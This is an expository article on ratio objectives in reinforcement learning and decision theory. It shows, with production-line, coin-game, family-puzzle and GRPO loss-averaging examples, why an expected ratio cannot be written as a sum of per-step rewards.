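# Why ratio objectives are not sums of per-step rewards, and what adding running totals to the state achieves

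## Decision processes, rewards and ratio objectives

A ratio objective scores an agent by dividing one accumulated quantity by another, as in successes per attempt, data sent per unit of energy, or maintenance cost per finished item. Engineers and investors often quote such figures. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error, normally scores the agent by the sum of the numbers it receives after each step. Much of the theory that makes reinforcement learning workable relies on that sum, so it matters whether a ratio can replace it and what would be lost.

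### States, actions and policies

The standard model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process. Van Roy (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes Lecture Notes 01*, specifies one by a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state given the current state and action. The process is called "Markov" because, once the current state and action are known, earlier events have no further influence on what comes next.

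*Semi-Symbolic Computation of Efficient Controllers in Probabilistic Environments* (von Essen, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2012) uses as a demonstration a production line with only two states, working and broken. A controller picks one of three speeds while the line works, and can only repair it once it breaks.

| Action | State in which it is available | Items made | Cost | Chance that the line is broken at the next step |
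|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | working | 1 | 2 | 0.10 |
| medium | working | 2 | 4 | 0.15 |
| fast | working | 3 | 7 | 0.20 |
| repair | broken | 0 | 5 | 0.01 |

A trajectory is one complete run of the process, a sequence of states and actions such as working, medium, working, medium, broken, repair and so on. A policy is a rule for choosing the actions. In Van Roy's general definition the rule may consult the whole history, meaning every state and action so far, and it may randomize. A memoryless policy consults the current state alone. (Van Roy calls such a policy "stationary"; "memoryless" is the term in von Essen and Jobstmann (2011), in *Synthesizing Systems with Optimal Average-Case Behavior for Ratio Objectives*, and it is the more descriptive of the two.)

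"Run at medium speed when working, repair when broken" is a memoryless policy for the production line. "Run fast until the line has made ten items, then run slow" is also sensible, but it is not memoryless, because the state "working" is the same after three items as after thirty. Following this policy requires keeping a count outside the state.

### Rewards, returns and the reward hypothesis

A per-step reward is a number that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. *Markov Decision Processes Lecture Notes 03* (Van Roy, 2025) defines the reward as a function of the state and action only. This doesn't change expected sums, because a reward that varies with the next state can always be replaced by its average over next states. In one of Van Roy's examples, a queue of customers, the reward is minus the number of people waiting. Rewards can also be sparse. In another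 example, a language model writes a solution to a mathematical problem, and each token (a short piece of text) is one action. The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it depends on whether the solution is correct.

The return combines all the rewards along a trajectory into one number. The plainest version is the total,

$$R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_T .$$

If the process never ends, the total usually grows without limit and cannot rank anything. The common remedy is a discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, which shrinks later rewards:

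$$R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward that arrives ten steps later than another of the same size counts for about 35% as much. Van Roy interprets discounting as mortality. The discounted sum equals the average total reward of an agent whose lifespan is random, with a mean of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is ten here. Another objective is the long-run average reward per step, which suits a system that runs more or less forever, such as a network switch or a factory.

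The return is random, so we compare policies by their expected return, the average over all the trajectories a policy might produce. An objective is additive if it equals the sum of per-step rewards along the trajectory.

The reward hypothesis, due to Richard Sutton, says that maximizing an expected sum of rewards can express any goal or purpose. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out the conditions under which it holds. An agent's preferences must satisfy the four classical axioms of expected-utility theory, plus a fifth axiom about what happens to a preference when the same step comes before two different histories. The fifth is needed because the reward must be Markov, which means it depends on the most recent experience and not on the full history of interaction (Abel and Ho, 2026, *The syntax and semantics of goals*). Without that restriction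 the hypothesis becomes nearly trivial. Bowling and colleagues note that the four classical axioms are then enough, because a reward with access to the whole history can track how good the history has become. Ratio objectives challenge the version of the hypothesis that requires a Markov reward.

### From per-step quantities to a ratio

Take two per-step quantities, $n$ and $d$. Each is a number that depends on the current state, the action and the next state, exactly like a reward. Adding them up along a trajectory gives the totals

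$$N = n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_T, \qquad D = d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_T,$$

and the ratio of the run is $N/D$. Some ratios are better when high (bits per joule) and others when low (cost per item), but nothing of substance hangs on the direction.

On the production line, let $n$ be the cost of a step and $d$ the number of items made in it. Suppose the controller runs the line at medium speed for two steps, the line breaks, a repair succeeds, and the controller then runs one slow step. The costs are 4, 4, 5 and 2, so the total cost is $N = 15$. The items made are 2, 2, 0 and 1, so the total is $D = 5$, and the run cost 3 per item. The repair step cost 5 and made nothing, so its cost per item is undefined unless it is combined with steps that made items.

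That sharing also decides which speed is best. Leaving repairs aside, slow and medium both cost 2 per item. Medium breaks the line one and a half times as often as slow but makes twice as many items, so each item carries a smaller part of the repair bill. Over a run that never ends, von Essen and colleagues' software finds that medium is optimal, at about 2.379 per item; the same arithmetic gives roughly 2.51 for slow and 2.67 for fast. (With finite, random runs it is less obvious what "the ratio" of a policy even is, because averaging the ratios of many runs and dividing the average totals can give different answers.)

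If $D$ is the same on every trajectory, a ratio is no harder than a sum. For example, if an agent always faces exactly 100 tasks, a reward of 1/100 for each success adds up to its success rate. The long-run average reward per step is also a ratio, with $d = 1$ at every step, and von Essen and Jobstmann treat it as a special case of their ratio objective. The difficulty arises when $D$ can vary between trajectories, so for any ratio used in practice, we need to know what changes the denominator.

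### Ratios in use, and what moves their denominators

An agent's success rate is successes divided by attempts, and its actions can affect the number of attempts as well as the number of successes. Von Essen and Jobstmann give an example in which a server handles requests from two clients and can acknowledge only one at a time. A request counts as served if the acknowledgment comes in the same step or the next one; after that it is lost. They minimize requests per useful acknowledgment, which is the inverse of the success rate. If the server leaves a request from one of the clients unanswered, the chance that this client sends another within the next two steps is 31/32. Ignoring this client therefore lowers the success rate both by losing a success and by adding requests to the count of attempts.

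Energy efficiency in radio networks is data delivered per unit of energy, in bits per joule. Enqvist, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamentals of Energy-Efficient Hardware Configurations for Wireless Links with Sleep Modes*, report that the International Telecommunication Union has set targets for it in the coming 6G standard, whereas earlier generations aimed at peak speed. Their model of a base station's power use includes the transmitted power, scaled up for amplifier losses, and a fixed draw for cooling, control signals and the oscillator. It also includes a draw for every antenna, part of which grows with bandwidth, and a term proportional to the data rate, so the numerator of the ratio also appears in the denominator. If the denominator counted only transmitted power, efficiency would be highest as the data rate approached zero, where a network is of little use. Including the fixed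 draw prevents this, because a station that is awake uses energy even when it sends almost nothing.

It also makes sleep attractive, and an agent can learn when to sleep. Masrur, Güvenç and López-Pérez (2025), in *Energy-Efficient Sleep Mode Optimization in 5G mmWave Networks*, trained one reinforcement-learning agent per base station to decide when to switch it off, and reached up to 0.60 megabits per joule in simulation. Each decision to sleep lowers the energy total $D$, and may also lower the data total $N$ if users near that station lose coverage. The size of both changes depends on where the users are.

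In the design of reliable hardware and software, the environment can instead determine the denominator. Bloem, Greimel and colleagues, in *Synthesizing Robust Systems*, look for the system that minimizes its own errors per environment error, so that a small disturbance does only a small amount of damage. Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues (2012), in *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY*, give the example of an arbiter, a circuit that grants two clients access to a shared resource. The design assumes that the clients never request access at the same moment. If they do, which counts as an environment error, one automatically generated circuit enters a state in which it never grants access again. A single error in the denominator then leads to errors in the numerator for as long as the clients keep making requests. Environment errors may come from bugs, operator mistakes or radiation that flips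 a bit in memory, none of which the arbiter controls.

A run without faults has $D = 0$, so $N/D$ is undefined. Von Essen and Jobstmann avoid this by adding 1 to the denominator. The effect of this change vanishes on an infinite run if $D$ keeps growing, but it remains on a short run, so using the fix for finite runs needs separate justification.

Unlike the other ratios, return per unit of risk, which investors call the Sharpe ratio, does not strictly fit the definition of $N/D$. Here "return" has its financial meaning, the gain of one period. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, describe the ratio as the additional return for each unit of risk, with the standard deviation of return as the measure of risk. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 paper, uses a version for a single run, the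 mean of the per-period returns divided by their standard deviation. A standard deviation is not a total of some per-step $d$, but the ratio is still closely related to $N/D$ because the standard deviation can be computed from the number of periods, the sum of the returns and the sum of their squares, which are all totals.

Every return, good or bad, changes the standard deviation in the ratio's denominator. After returns of 1 and 3, the mean is 2, the standard deviation is 1, and the ratio is 2. If the third return is 8, the mean doubles to 4, but the standard deviation nearly triples to about 2.94. The investor is richer, yet the ratio falls to about 1.36. Whether that is a flaw depends on how much one dislikes uneven gains, but it shows that the value of a single step can depend heavily on the steps around it.

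### The coin game

An example simpler than these, with little in it besides the ratio, comes from probability theory. A player tosses a fair coin at least once and may stop after any toss. The payoff is the number of heads divided by the number of tosses, so three heads in five tosses pay 0.6. The player may go on for any finite number of tosses and wants the highest expected payoff (Vecer, 2026, *An $O(n^{-1/2})$ remainder for the Chow-Robbins stopping boundary*). The game seems to go back to Leo Breiman, who posed it in 1964 in connection with tests of extrasensory perception, according to *Exact Solution to the Chow-Robbins Game for almost all n* (2022). Yuan-Shih Chow and Herbert Robbins published the first analysis a year later, and it is now called the Chow-Robbins game.

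In the notation above, $n$ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and $d$ is 1 for every toss. The first toss is compulsory, so $D$ is at least 1. After that, the player alone determines $D$ by deciding when to stop.

As a decision process, the game has almost no state, because the coin does not change and earlier tosses do not affect later ones. The state only has to record whether the game has begun, whether it is over, and how the last toss fell (so that $n$ is a proper per-step quantity). A player with nine heads in ten tosses is therefore in the same state as a player with one head in ten if both have just thrown heads. Van Roy writes, about a quite different example, that "States must encode information required to compute rewards." The coin game's payoff is the number of heads divided by the number of tosses, and the state contains neither number.

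## Three objectives that are all called "the ratio"

The coin game's objective is each game's heads divided by its tosses, averaged over many games. Dividing the total heads from all the games by the total tosses gives a different result, although people call both "the ratio" of a policy.

The expected ratio divides within each run and then averages over runs:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{N}{D}\right].$$

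The ratio of expected totals averages the numerator and the denominator separately, and then divides:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[N]}{\mathbb{E}[D]}.$$

The long-run ratio belongs to a single run that never ends:

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{n_1+n_2+\dots+n_T}{d_1+d_2+\dots+d_T}.$$

Suppose an agent succeeds at 9 of 10 attempts in one run and at 9 of 90 in another. Its success rates are 90% and 10%, which average 50%. Its pooled rate is 18 successes in 100 attempts, or 18%. A customer who will see only one run and wants to know what success rate to expect needs the expected ratio. A company that pays for every attempt in every run needs the ratio of expected totals. The long-run ratio suits a run that never ends, because such a run has no final totals to divide.

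Since $N$ is $D$ times $N/D$, and the mean of a product is the product of the means plus the covariance, we can write down the gap between the first two exactly:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[N]}{\mathbb{E}[D]} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{N}{D}\right] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(D,\,N/D)}{\mathbb{E}[D]}.$$

The covariance is negative when runs with large denominators tend to have low ratios. In the example, the run with 90 attempts had a low ratio, so pooling lowers the figure.

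### The family puzzle

In a well-known puzzle, every family in a country has children until its first boy and then stops. Boys and girls are equally likely at each birth. What share of the children are boys?

A family with $k$ children has $k-1$ girls followed by one boy, which happens with probability $2^{-k}$. The expected numbers among 1,024 families are as follows.

| Children in the family | Families | Boys | Children in total | Boys' share within each family |
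|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 512 | 512 | 1 |
| 2 | 256 | 256 | 512 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 128 | 128 | 384 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 64 | 64 | 256 | 1/4 |
| 5 or more | 64 | 64 | 384 | 0.17 on average |
| All | 1,024 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 0.693 on average |

Here a run is one family, $N$ is its number of boys (always 1) and $D$ is its number of children. The expected ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{N}{D}\right]=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{2^{-k}}{k}=\ln 2\approx 0.693,$$

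because $x + x^2/2 + x^3/3 + \dots$ equals $-\ln(1-x)$, and $x$ is 1/2. The expected number of children is $\sum k\,2^{-k} = 2$, so the ratio of expected totals is 1/2.

Both answers are correct. If we pick a family at random and then one of its children at random, the child is a boy with probability 0.693. If we pick a child at random from the whole country, the probability is about 1/2. Families with one child, always a boy, make up half of the families but have only a quarter of the children. *A Common Structure Behind Birth Stopping Rules* (Viana, 2026) reports that Steven Landsburg posed the puzzle on his blog in 2010 and pointed out the difference between the two averages.

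The 1/2 does not depend on the details of the stopping rule. *Mathematics of Family Planning in Talmud* (Blatt, Freiberg and Shikhman, 2024) proves that, for every rule of the form "continue until there are at least so many boys and so many girls", the average number of boys divided by the average number of girls equals the odds of a boy at a single birth. One of its proofs works like a fair bet. If a boy has probability $p$, each boy scores $1/p$ and each girl scores $-1/(1-p)$, so a birth adds $1-1=0$ to the score on average. Parents cannot see the future, and their expected number of children is finite under these rules, so the expected final score is zero whichever of these rules they follow. Hence $\mathbb{E}[\text{boys}]/p = \mathbb{E}[\text{girls}]/(1-p)$, which rearranges to the result.

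A stopping rule can, however, change the expected ratio. The rabbinical school of Shammai required each family to have two boys. Blatt and colleagues find that under this rule girls make up half of all children, but the average share of girls within a family is only $2\ln 2 - 1 \approx 0.386$. They conclude that the rule does not discriminate for society as a whole, although individual families may well perceive some discrimination.

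The same argument applies to the coin game. Any stopping rule with a finite expected number of tosses gives expected heads over expected tosses of exactly 1/2, so under the ratio of expected totals the player has nothing to decide. Under the expected ratio, stopping matters a great deal. Propp (2025), in *Estimating π with a Coin*, proved that a player who stops as soon as heads outnumber tails averages a fraction of $\pi/4 \approx 0.785$, which is not quite the best possible. (The expected number of tosses under this rule is infinite, so its ratio of expected totals is not even defined.)

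### Pooling a few families

Between one family and a whole country there are groups of intermediate size. Take two families together and divide their two boys by their combined number of children, $m$. The last child of the second family is a boy, and the other boy can be any of the $m-1$ earlier children, so a total of $m$ has probability $(m-1)2^{-m}$. The expected pooled share is

$$\sum_{m=2}^{\infty}\frac{2}{m}\,(m-1)\,2^{-m} = 2-2\ln 2\approx 0.614.$$

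For $n$ families, Viana gives a formula that follows from earlier work by Zare and Griffiths. It is stated for families that stop at the first girl; with the sexes swapped to match this puzzle, the expected share of boys is

$$1-\left(\frac{n}{n+1}-\frac{n}{n+2}+\frac{n}{n+3}-\dots\right).$$

This comes to 0.579 for three families, 0.525 for ten and 0.5025 for a hundred. The excess over one half is close to $1/(4n)$ for $n$ families, so it approaches zero as $n$ grows but never reaches it for a finite group.

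Viana also proves, more generally, that if each family stops when its boys first equal a fixed multiple of its girls plus the family's own threshold, the expected pooled share depends on the thresholds only through their sum. With the multiple set to zero, one family that waits for two boys is equivalent to two families that each wait for one, because cutting the larger family's birth record just after its first boy gives two pieces, each with the same probabilities as a one-boy family. This is why the expected girls' share in a two-boy family (0.386) and the expected boys' share in two pooled one-boy families (0.614) add up to 1.

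### When the three agree

If $D$ is the same in every run, the expected ratio equals the ratio of expected totals, because dividing by a constant before or after averaging gives the same result. In the families example, this happens if we count girls per boy. Every family has exactly one boy, so the denominator is always 1, and the expected ratio and the ratio of expected totals are both 1.

The long-run ratio equals the ratio of expected totals over one cycle when the run keeps returning to some state, which divides it into cycles. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses this fact for the average reward per step, which equals the expected reward in one cycle divided by the cycle's expected length. The cycles are independent and have the same distribution, so after many cycles each total is close to its expected value per cycle times the number of cycles, which cancels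 in the ratio.

We can check this on the production line from the previous section, where a cycle runs from one successful repair to the next. At medium speed, the line works for 1/0.15, or about 6.67, steps on average before it breaks, and a repair takes about 1.01 steps on average. The expected cost of a cycle is 26.67 for production plus 5.05 for repair, and the expected output is 13.33 items. Dividing the expected cost by the expected output gives 2.379 per item, which matches what von Essen and colleagues' software found for the unending run.

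Someone might instead work out the cost per item in each cycle and average those figures. The results are different.

| Speed | Long-run cost per item | Average of each cycle's cost per item |
|---|---|---|
| slow | 2.51 | 3.29 |
| medium | 2.38 | 2.85 |
| fast | 2.67 | 3.01 |

Medium is still the cheapest, but fast is now cheaper than slow. The order changes because of cycles in which the line breaks after a single step. At slow speed, such a cycle makes one item for a cost of 7, while at fast speed it makes three items for a cost of 12, or 4 each. The expected ratio gives these short cycles the same weight as long ones, although they produce few of the items.

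The objectives can differ even when a run never ends, because different runs may settle to different averages. Suppose a coin toss sends a delivery robot to a flat district or a hilly one, where it stays forever. It makes 4 deliveries a day in either, but uses 1 kilowatt-hour a day in the flat district and 4 in the hilly one. Its long-run ratio is 4 deliveries per kilowatt-hour in the flat district and 1 in the hilly one, so the expected ratio is 2.5. Expected deliveries divided by expected energy is 4/2.5, or 1.6. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes for Efficiency with Surveillance Tasks* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2024) defines long-run efficiency as the limit of the expected ratio, which would be 2.5 here. That definition reduces to a quotient of two long-run averages when the policy leads to a single set of states that the system keeps revisiting.

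A similar condition appears when steps take varying amounts of time. One can then define average cost as expected cost divided by expected time after a given number of steps, or as expected cost up to a fixed time divided by that time. *On the equivalence of two expected average cost criteria* (Jaśkiewicz, 2013) proves that both definitions lead to the same equation for the optimal policy if the process is stable enough.

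### Which one a stated percentage means

We can tell a ratio of totals from an expected ratio by checking whether two grand totals are enough to compute the figure. "Half of the children are boys" is a ratio of totals because we can compute it from the number of boys and the number of children. For "the average family is 69% boys", we need the share in every family, so it is an expected ratio. When the wording is unclear, we can ask whether a run with 1,000 attempts counted more than a run with 10.

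The treatment of empty runs is another clue to which ratio is meant. A run with no attempts adds nothing to either grand total, but it has no success rate of its own, so anyone who averages the rates must leave it out or assign it a value. An average of daily or weekly rates pools the runs within each period and then gives every period the same weight. Like the share in ten pooled families, this average can fall between the expected ratio and the ratio of expected totals, so readers need the batch size to interpret it.

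### Averaging the loss of a language model

Developers of language models face the same choice when they average the training loss, the number whose gradient determines how to adjust the model. Each response earns a reward for being correct, so the goal of this training is not a ratio. A ratio appears only because responses differ in length and the software must combine the contributions of all their tokens.

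*DeepSeekMath* (Shao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of $G$ responses to one question. Every token in a response then receives the same "advantage", which is positive if the response scored above the group's average and negative if it scored below. Let $L_i$ be the length of response $i$ and $\ell_{i,t}$ the loss contribution of its token $t$. GRPO averages these losses within each response and then across responses. *DAPO* (2025) averages them over all the tokens in the group at once. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Dr. GRPO, which divides the summed losses by a constant $M$, such as the maximum permitted length.

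| Method | Averaged loss | Weight of one token |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | $\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \frac{1}{L_i}\sum_t \ell_{i,t}$ | $1/(G L_i)$ |
| DAPO | $\frac{1}{\sum_i L_i}\sum_i\sum_t \ell_{i,t}$ | $1/\sum_i L_i$ |
| Dr. GRPO | $\frac{1}{GM}\sum_i\sum_t \ell_{i,t}$ | $1/(GM)$ |

GRPO's formula has the form of an expected ratio. DAPO's is a pooled ratio over a finite group, like the share you get by pooling a few families. Dr. GRPO's has no variable denominator, so it is a plain sum multiplied by a constant.

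If a group contains two wrong answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, GRPO gives each token of the longer answer a tenth of the penalty it gives each token of the shorter one. Liu and colleagues argue that this trains the model to write short correct answers and long incorrect ones. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. With GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made incorrect responses to test questions substantially shorter. However, Dr. GRPO also drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing by length.

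The effect on accuracy is smaller and less consistent. In *DAPO*, pooling the tokens raised the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 41 to 42, and the stated benefit was mainly steadier training. In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) changed only the divisor, keeping the advantage formula fixed. Across four combinations of task and model size, average accuracy was 0.680 with GRPO's divisor, 0.672 with DAPO's and 0.662 with Dr. GRPO's. They attribute the differences to noise, because long responses give more variable gradients and dividing by length dampens them. But their analysis treats the lengths as fixed, so it leaves out any tendency of wrong answers to be longer, which is the covariance that makes the averages differ.

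*Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency. If wrong answers are on average twice as long as right ones, pooling gives a wrong answer twice the weight of a right one on average. Pooling reached higher peak accuracy than GRPO's rule on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose response lengths varied widely. On Qwen3-1.7B, where right and wrong answers differed more in length, GRPO's rule finished ahead on both training sets, by 0.448 to 0.436 and by 0.461 to 0.435.

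Even the effect on length can change direction. *DAPO* attributes an unhealthy growth in length to GRPO's averaging, whereas *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that pooling produced longer responses but not necessarily better accuracy. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) may reconcile these findings. Dividing by each response's length favours short answers when most answers are right and long ones when most are wrong, and in GRPO these effects roughly balance.

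For agents that use tools, developers must also decide what counts as one run, because the software may split a single attempt at a task into several training samples. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) recommends pooling all the tokens of an attempt and then averaging over attempts. Averaging over samples would give an attempt more weight merely because it was split into more samples, and the number of samples often depends on incidental details, such as how the software re-splits text into tokens.

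## Why no sum of per-step rewards reproduces a ratio

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs an objective that splits into a separate contribution from each step. Neither the ratio of a run nor the expected ratio splits this way once the denominator can vary. The weakest version of this claim is that no sum of per-step rewards equals the ratio. A stronger version is that no such sum even ranks runs in the same order as the ratio. The strongest is that no such sum gives the same ranking even if we allow discounts or multipliers that change from step to step. Each version relies on particular features of the decision process, and without them a ratio can be a sum of per-step rewards.

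### The segment-exchange test

Suppose an agent's score is its success rate. After every attempt it returns to a state called "ready", where it can try another task or stop. (On the way it passes through a state "passed" or "failed", so that a success is a proper per-step quantity.)

Cut a run in two at "ready". Let $x$ and $x'$ be two possible first segments and $y$ and $y'$ two possible second segments. All of them meet in the same state, so the agent can follow either first segment with either second segment, which gives four runs. A per-step reward does not depend on the rest of the run, so a segment earns the same total reward whatever comes before or after it. If $R$ is the total reward of a run, then

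$$R(xy) - R(xy') - R(x'y) + R(x'y') = 0,$$

because the total of each segment appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. In other words, replacing $y'$ by $y$ gains the same amount after $x$ as after $x'$.

We can try this on the success rate. The first segment is a single attempt, which either succeeds or fails. The second segment is either one success in one attempt or one success in three attempts.

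| First segment | Followed by 1 success in 1 attempt | Followed by 1 success in 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| success | 2/2 = 1 | 2/4 = 1/2 |
| failure | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Here the combination is $1 - \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 = \tfrac14$, which is not zero, so no per-step rewards add up to the ratio on all four runs. Multiplying the ratio by a nonzero constant only rescales the 1/4, and adding a constant to every run cancels out, so neither makes the combination zero. This happens because an initial success adds 1/2 to the ratio of a run with two attempts, but only 1/4 to the ratio of a run with four. The length of the run is not yet determined when the agent makes its first attempt, so no single reward for that attempt is right in both cases.

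To see what causes the discrepancy in general, let the first segments have totals $(n, d)$ and $(n', d)$, and the second segments $(m, e)$ and $(m', e')$. Then

$$\frac{n+m}{d+e}-\frac{n+m'}{d+e'}-\frac{n'+m}{d+e}+\frac{n'+m'}{d+e'} = (n-n')\left[\frac{1}{d+e}-\frac{1}{d+e'}\right].$$

The numerators $m$ and $m'$ of the second segments cancel, and the remaining expression is zero only if the first segments have equal numerators or the second segments have equal denominators. So the proof needs only one state that the agent can reach with two different numerators and the same denominator, and from which it can continue with two different denominators. If $e$ always equals $e'$, the test produces no contradiction.

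The test also applies to rewards that depend on the step number, including discounted rewards. The two first segments in the example have the same number of steps, so each second segment starts at the same step in both of its runs, and the rewards cancel as before.

The expected ratio fails for the same reason. Let the first attempt succeed half the time, and compare two policies. One chooses the short continuation after a success and the long one after a failure, and the other does the reverse. Under any sum of per-step rewards the two policies are equally good, because each segment turns up half the time under both. But their expected ratios are $(1 + \tfrac14)/2 = 0.625$ and $(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12)/2 = 0.5$. (Both have an expected numerator of 1.5 and an expected denominator of 3, so their ratio of expected totals is the same, and that objective needs a separate argument.)

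If we reward the agent for each change in the running ratio, the rewards add up to the final ratio, but they are not per-step rewards because they depend on the agent's earlier record as well as on the state, action and next state. For example, a success that takes the record from 0 out of 1 to 1 out of 2 gives a reward of 0.5, whereas one that takes it from 9 out of 10 to 10 out of 11 gives about 0.009. The agent takes the same action and goes from "ready" to "passed" in both cases, so a per-step reward would have to be the same.

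These difference rewards are an example of the history-based rewards that make the reward hypothesis nearly trivial. Bowling and colleagues point out that computing such a reward generally requires remembering the whole history, which an agent with limited resources may be unable to do. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) add that such rewards are a doubtful target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length. For a ratio, the agent needs to know only $N$ and $D$ from the history, so the difference reward is practical once the state contains these running totals.

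### The same continuation, preferred and rejected

An agent choosing between two certain outcomes only needs to know which is better, so a sum that ranked runs in the same order as the ratio would be enough, even if it didn't equal the ratio. Taking a logarithm sometimes gives such a sum. For example, the probability that several independent steps all succeed is the product of their probabilities, and the logarithm of that product is a sum that ranks plans in the same order.

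The four runs in the table seem to be an example of this. If the reward is 0 for an initial success and −1 for an initial failure, then 0 for the short continuation and −1 for the long one, the totals are 0, −1, −1 and −2. These are the base-2 logarithms of 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, so the sum puts these runs in the right order but doesn't reproduce their values.

The pattern does not hold for other histories. For example, an agent in "ready" can either stop immediately or continue, making two attempts of which one succeeds, and then stop.

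| Record so far | Ratio if the agent stops | Ratio if it continues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 out of 1 | 0 | 1/3 ≈ 0.333 |
| 9 out of 10 | 0.9 | 10/12 ≈ 0.833 |

Continuing is better after the first history and worse after the second. This reversal is impossible with a sum of per-step rewards. The state is the same after both histories, so the difference between the two options' totals is also the same.

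The reversal follows from how ratios combine. If a continuation adds $m$ to the numerator and $e$ to the denominator, the new ratio is a weighted average of the old ratio and the continuation's own:

$$\frac{N+m}{D+e} = \frac{D}{D+e}\cdot\frac{N}{D} + \frac{e}{D+e}\cdot\frac{m}{e}.$$

A continuation therefore raises the ratio exactly when $m/e$ is greater than $N/D$. For example, one success in two attempts raises a ratio below 50% and lowers one above it. For a preference reversal, we need a state where the agent can stop, and which it can reach with $N/D$ either above or below $m/e$, depending on its history.

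This rules out logarithms and every other increasing function of the ratio, because they all leave the order of runs unchanged. The logarithm splits the ratio into two terms, $\ln(N/D) = \ln N - \ln D$, but neither term is a sum of per-step rewards. The tenth success adds about 0.105 to $\ln N$ and the hundredth adds about 0.010, so the contribution of a success again depends on the count so far.

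*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a broader result about a single discounted return. For discount factors of at least 0.5, if two reward functions put all trajectories in the same order, then one return equals the other times a positive constant, plus a constant. So, apart from trivial cases, the logarithm of a return is not a return for any reward, and neither are the exponential and quadratic functions that economists use to model risk aversion. The paper's informal explanation is close to the one for ratios. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already collected, but a sum of per-step rewards gives the agent no reason to consider that amount.

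Making the reward depend on time doesn't solve the problem. If the agent makes an attempt at every step, such a reward can separate a record of 0 out of 1 from one of 9 out of 10 by rewarding the agent for continuing at step 1 and penalizing it for continuing at step 10. This fails if the agent can wait. Nine idle steps, which add nothing to $N$ or $D$, bring the agent with 0 out of 1 to step 10 as well, where it should still make the opposite choice from the agent with 9 out of 10. Even without idle steps, records of 9 out of 10 and 0 out of 10 both occur at step 10, and the continuation that lowers the first ratio raises the second to 1 out of 12. Ordinary discounting also fails, because it multiplies the advantage of continuing by a positive number and so can't change its sign.

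The coin game has the same feature, though its continuations are uncertain. The two players from earlier are in the same state after ten tosses, one with nine heads and the other with one. If the player with nine heads tosses once more and then stops, the expected payoff falls from 0.9 to 9.5/11, or about 0.864. For the player with one head, it rises from 0.1 to 1.5/11, or about 0.136.

This is a serious obstacle for dynamic programming, the standard way to solve a decision process, which works backwards from the end and stores one value and one best action for each state. After a reversal, no single entry for "ready" is correct. Ma and Liu report that two difficulties prevent them from applying dynamic programming directly to the Sharpe ratio, so they have to transform the objective first.

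Some other objectives also can't be expressed as sums of per-step rewards. Abel and colleagues proved that some orderings of trajectories match no per-step reward in a given environment, even with discounting. One of their examples is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, but no reward ranks those four above all the others. They also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no matching reward. Because those sets were arbitrary, the experiment doesn't measure how often objectives that people care about have no matching reward.

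### Memorylessness and additivity

The argument so far has relied on particular runs. With utility theory, we can identify the general principle that a ratio violates, and therefore which repairs can't work. The theory's basic object is a lottery, which is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. A policy acting in an uncertain environment produces a lottery over runs.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave four axioms for preferences between lotteries. Completeness means that any two lotteries can be compared. Transitivity means that if $A$ is at least as good as $B$ and $B$ is at least as good as $C$, then $A$ is at least as good as $C$. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, at the same odds, leaves the preference between them unchanged. Continuity means that if $A$ is better than $B$ and $B$ is better than $C$, some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is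 exactly as good as $B$. Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if they rank lotteries by the expected value of some number assigned to each outcome.

The expected ratio is the expected value of a number, $N/D$, assigned to each run. Maximizing it therefore satisfies all four axioms and is coherent by their standard, provided that $D$ is positive on every run. The reason no sum of per-step rewards reproduces it must involve time, which the four axioms do not mention.

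Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, add time with an axiom that they call memorylessness. Let $\tau$ be a history that ends in state $s$, let $L$ and $M$ be lotteries over runs that start in $s$, and let $\tau \cdot L$ mean that $\tau$ happens first and $L$ follows. Then

$$\tau \cdot L \succsim \tau \cdot M \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad L \succsim M,$$

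where $\succsim$ means "is at least as good as". The agent can ignore how it got to $s$ when it compares ways to go on.

They prove that preferences satisfy the four classical axioms and memorylessness if and only if there are two numbers for each transition $t$, a reward $r(t)$ and a positive multiplier $m(t)$, such that the utility of a run is

$$u(t \cdot \tau) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(\tau).$$

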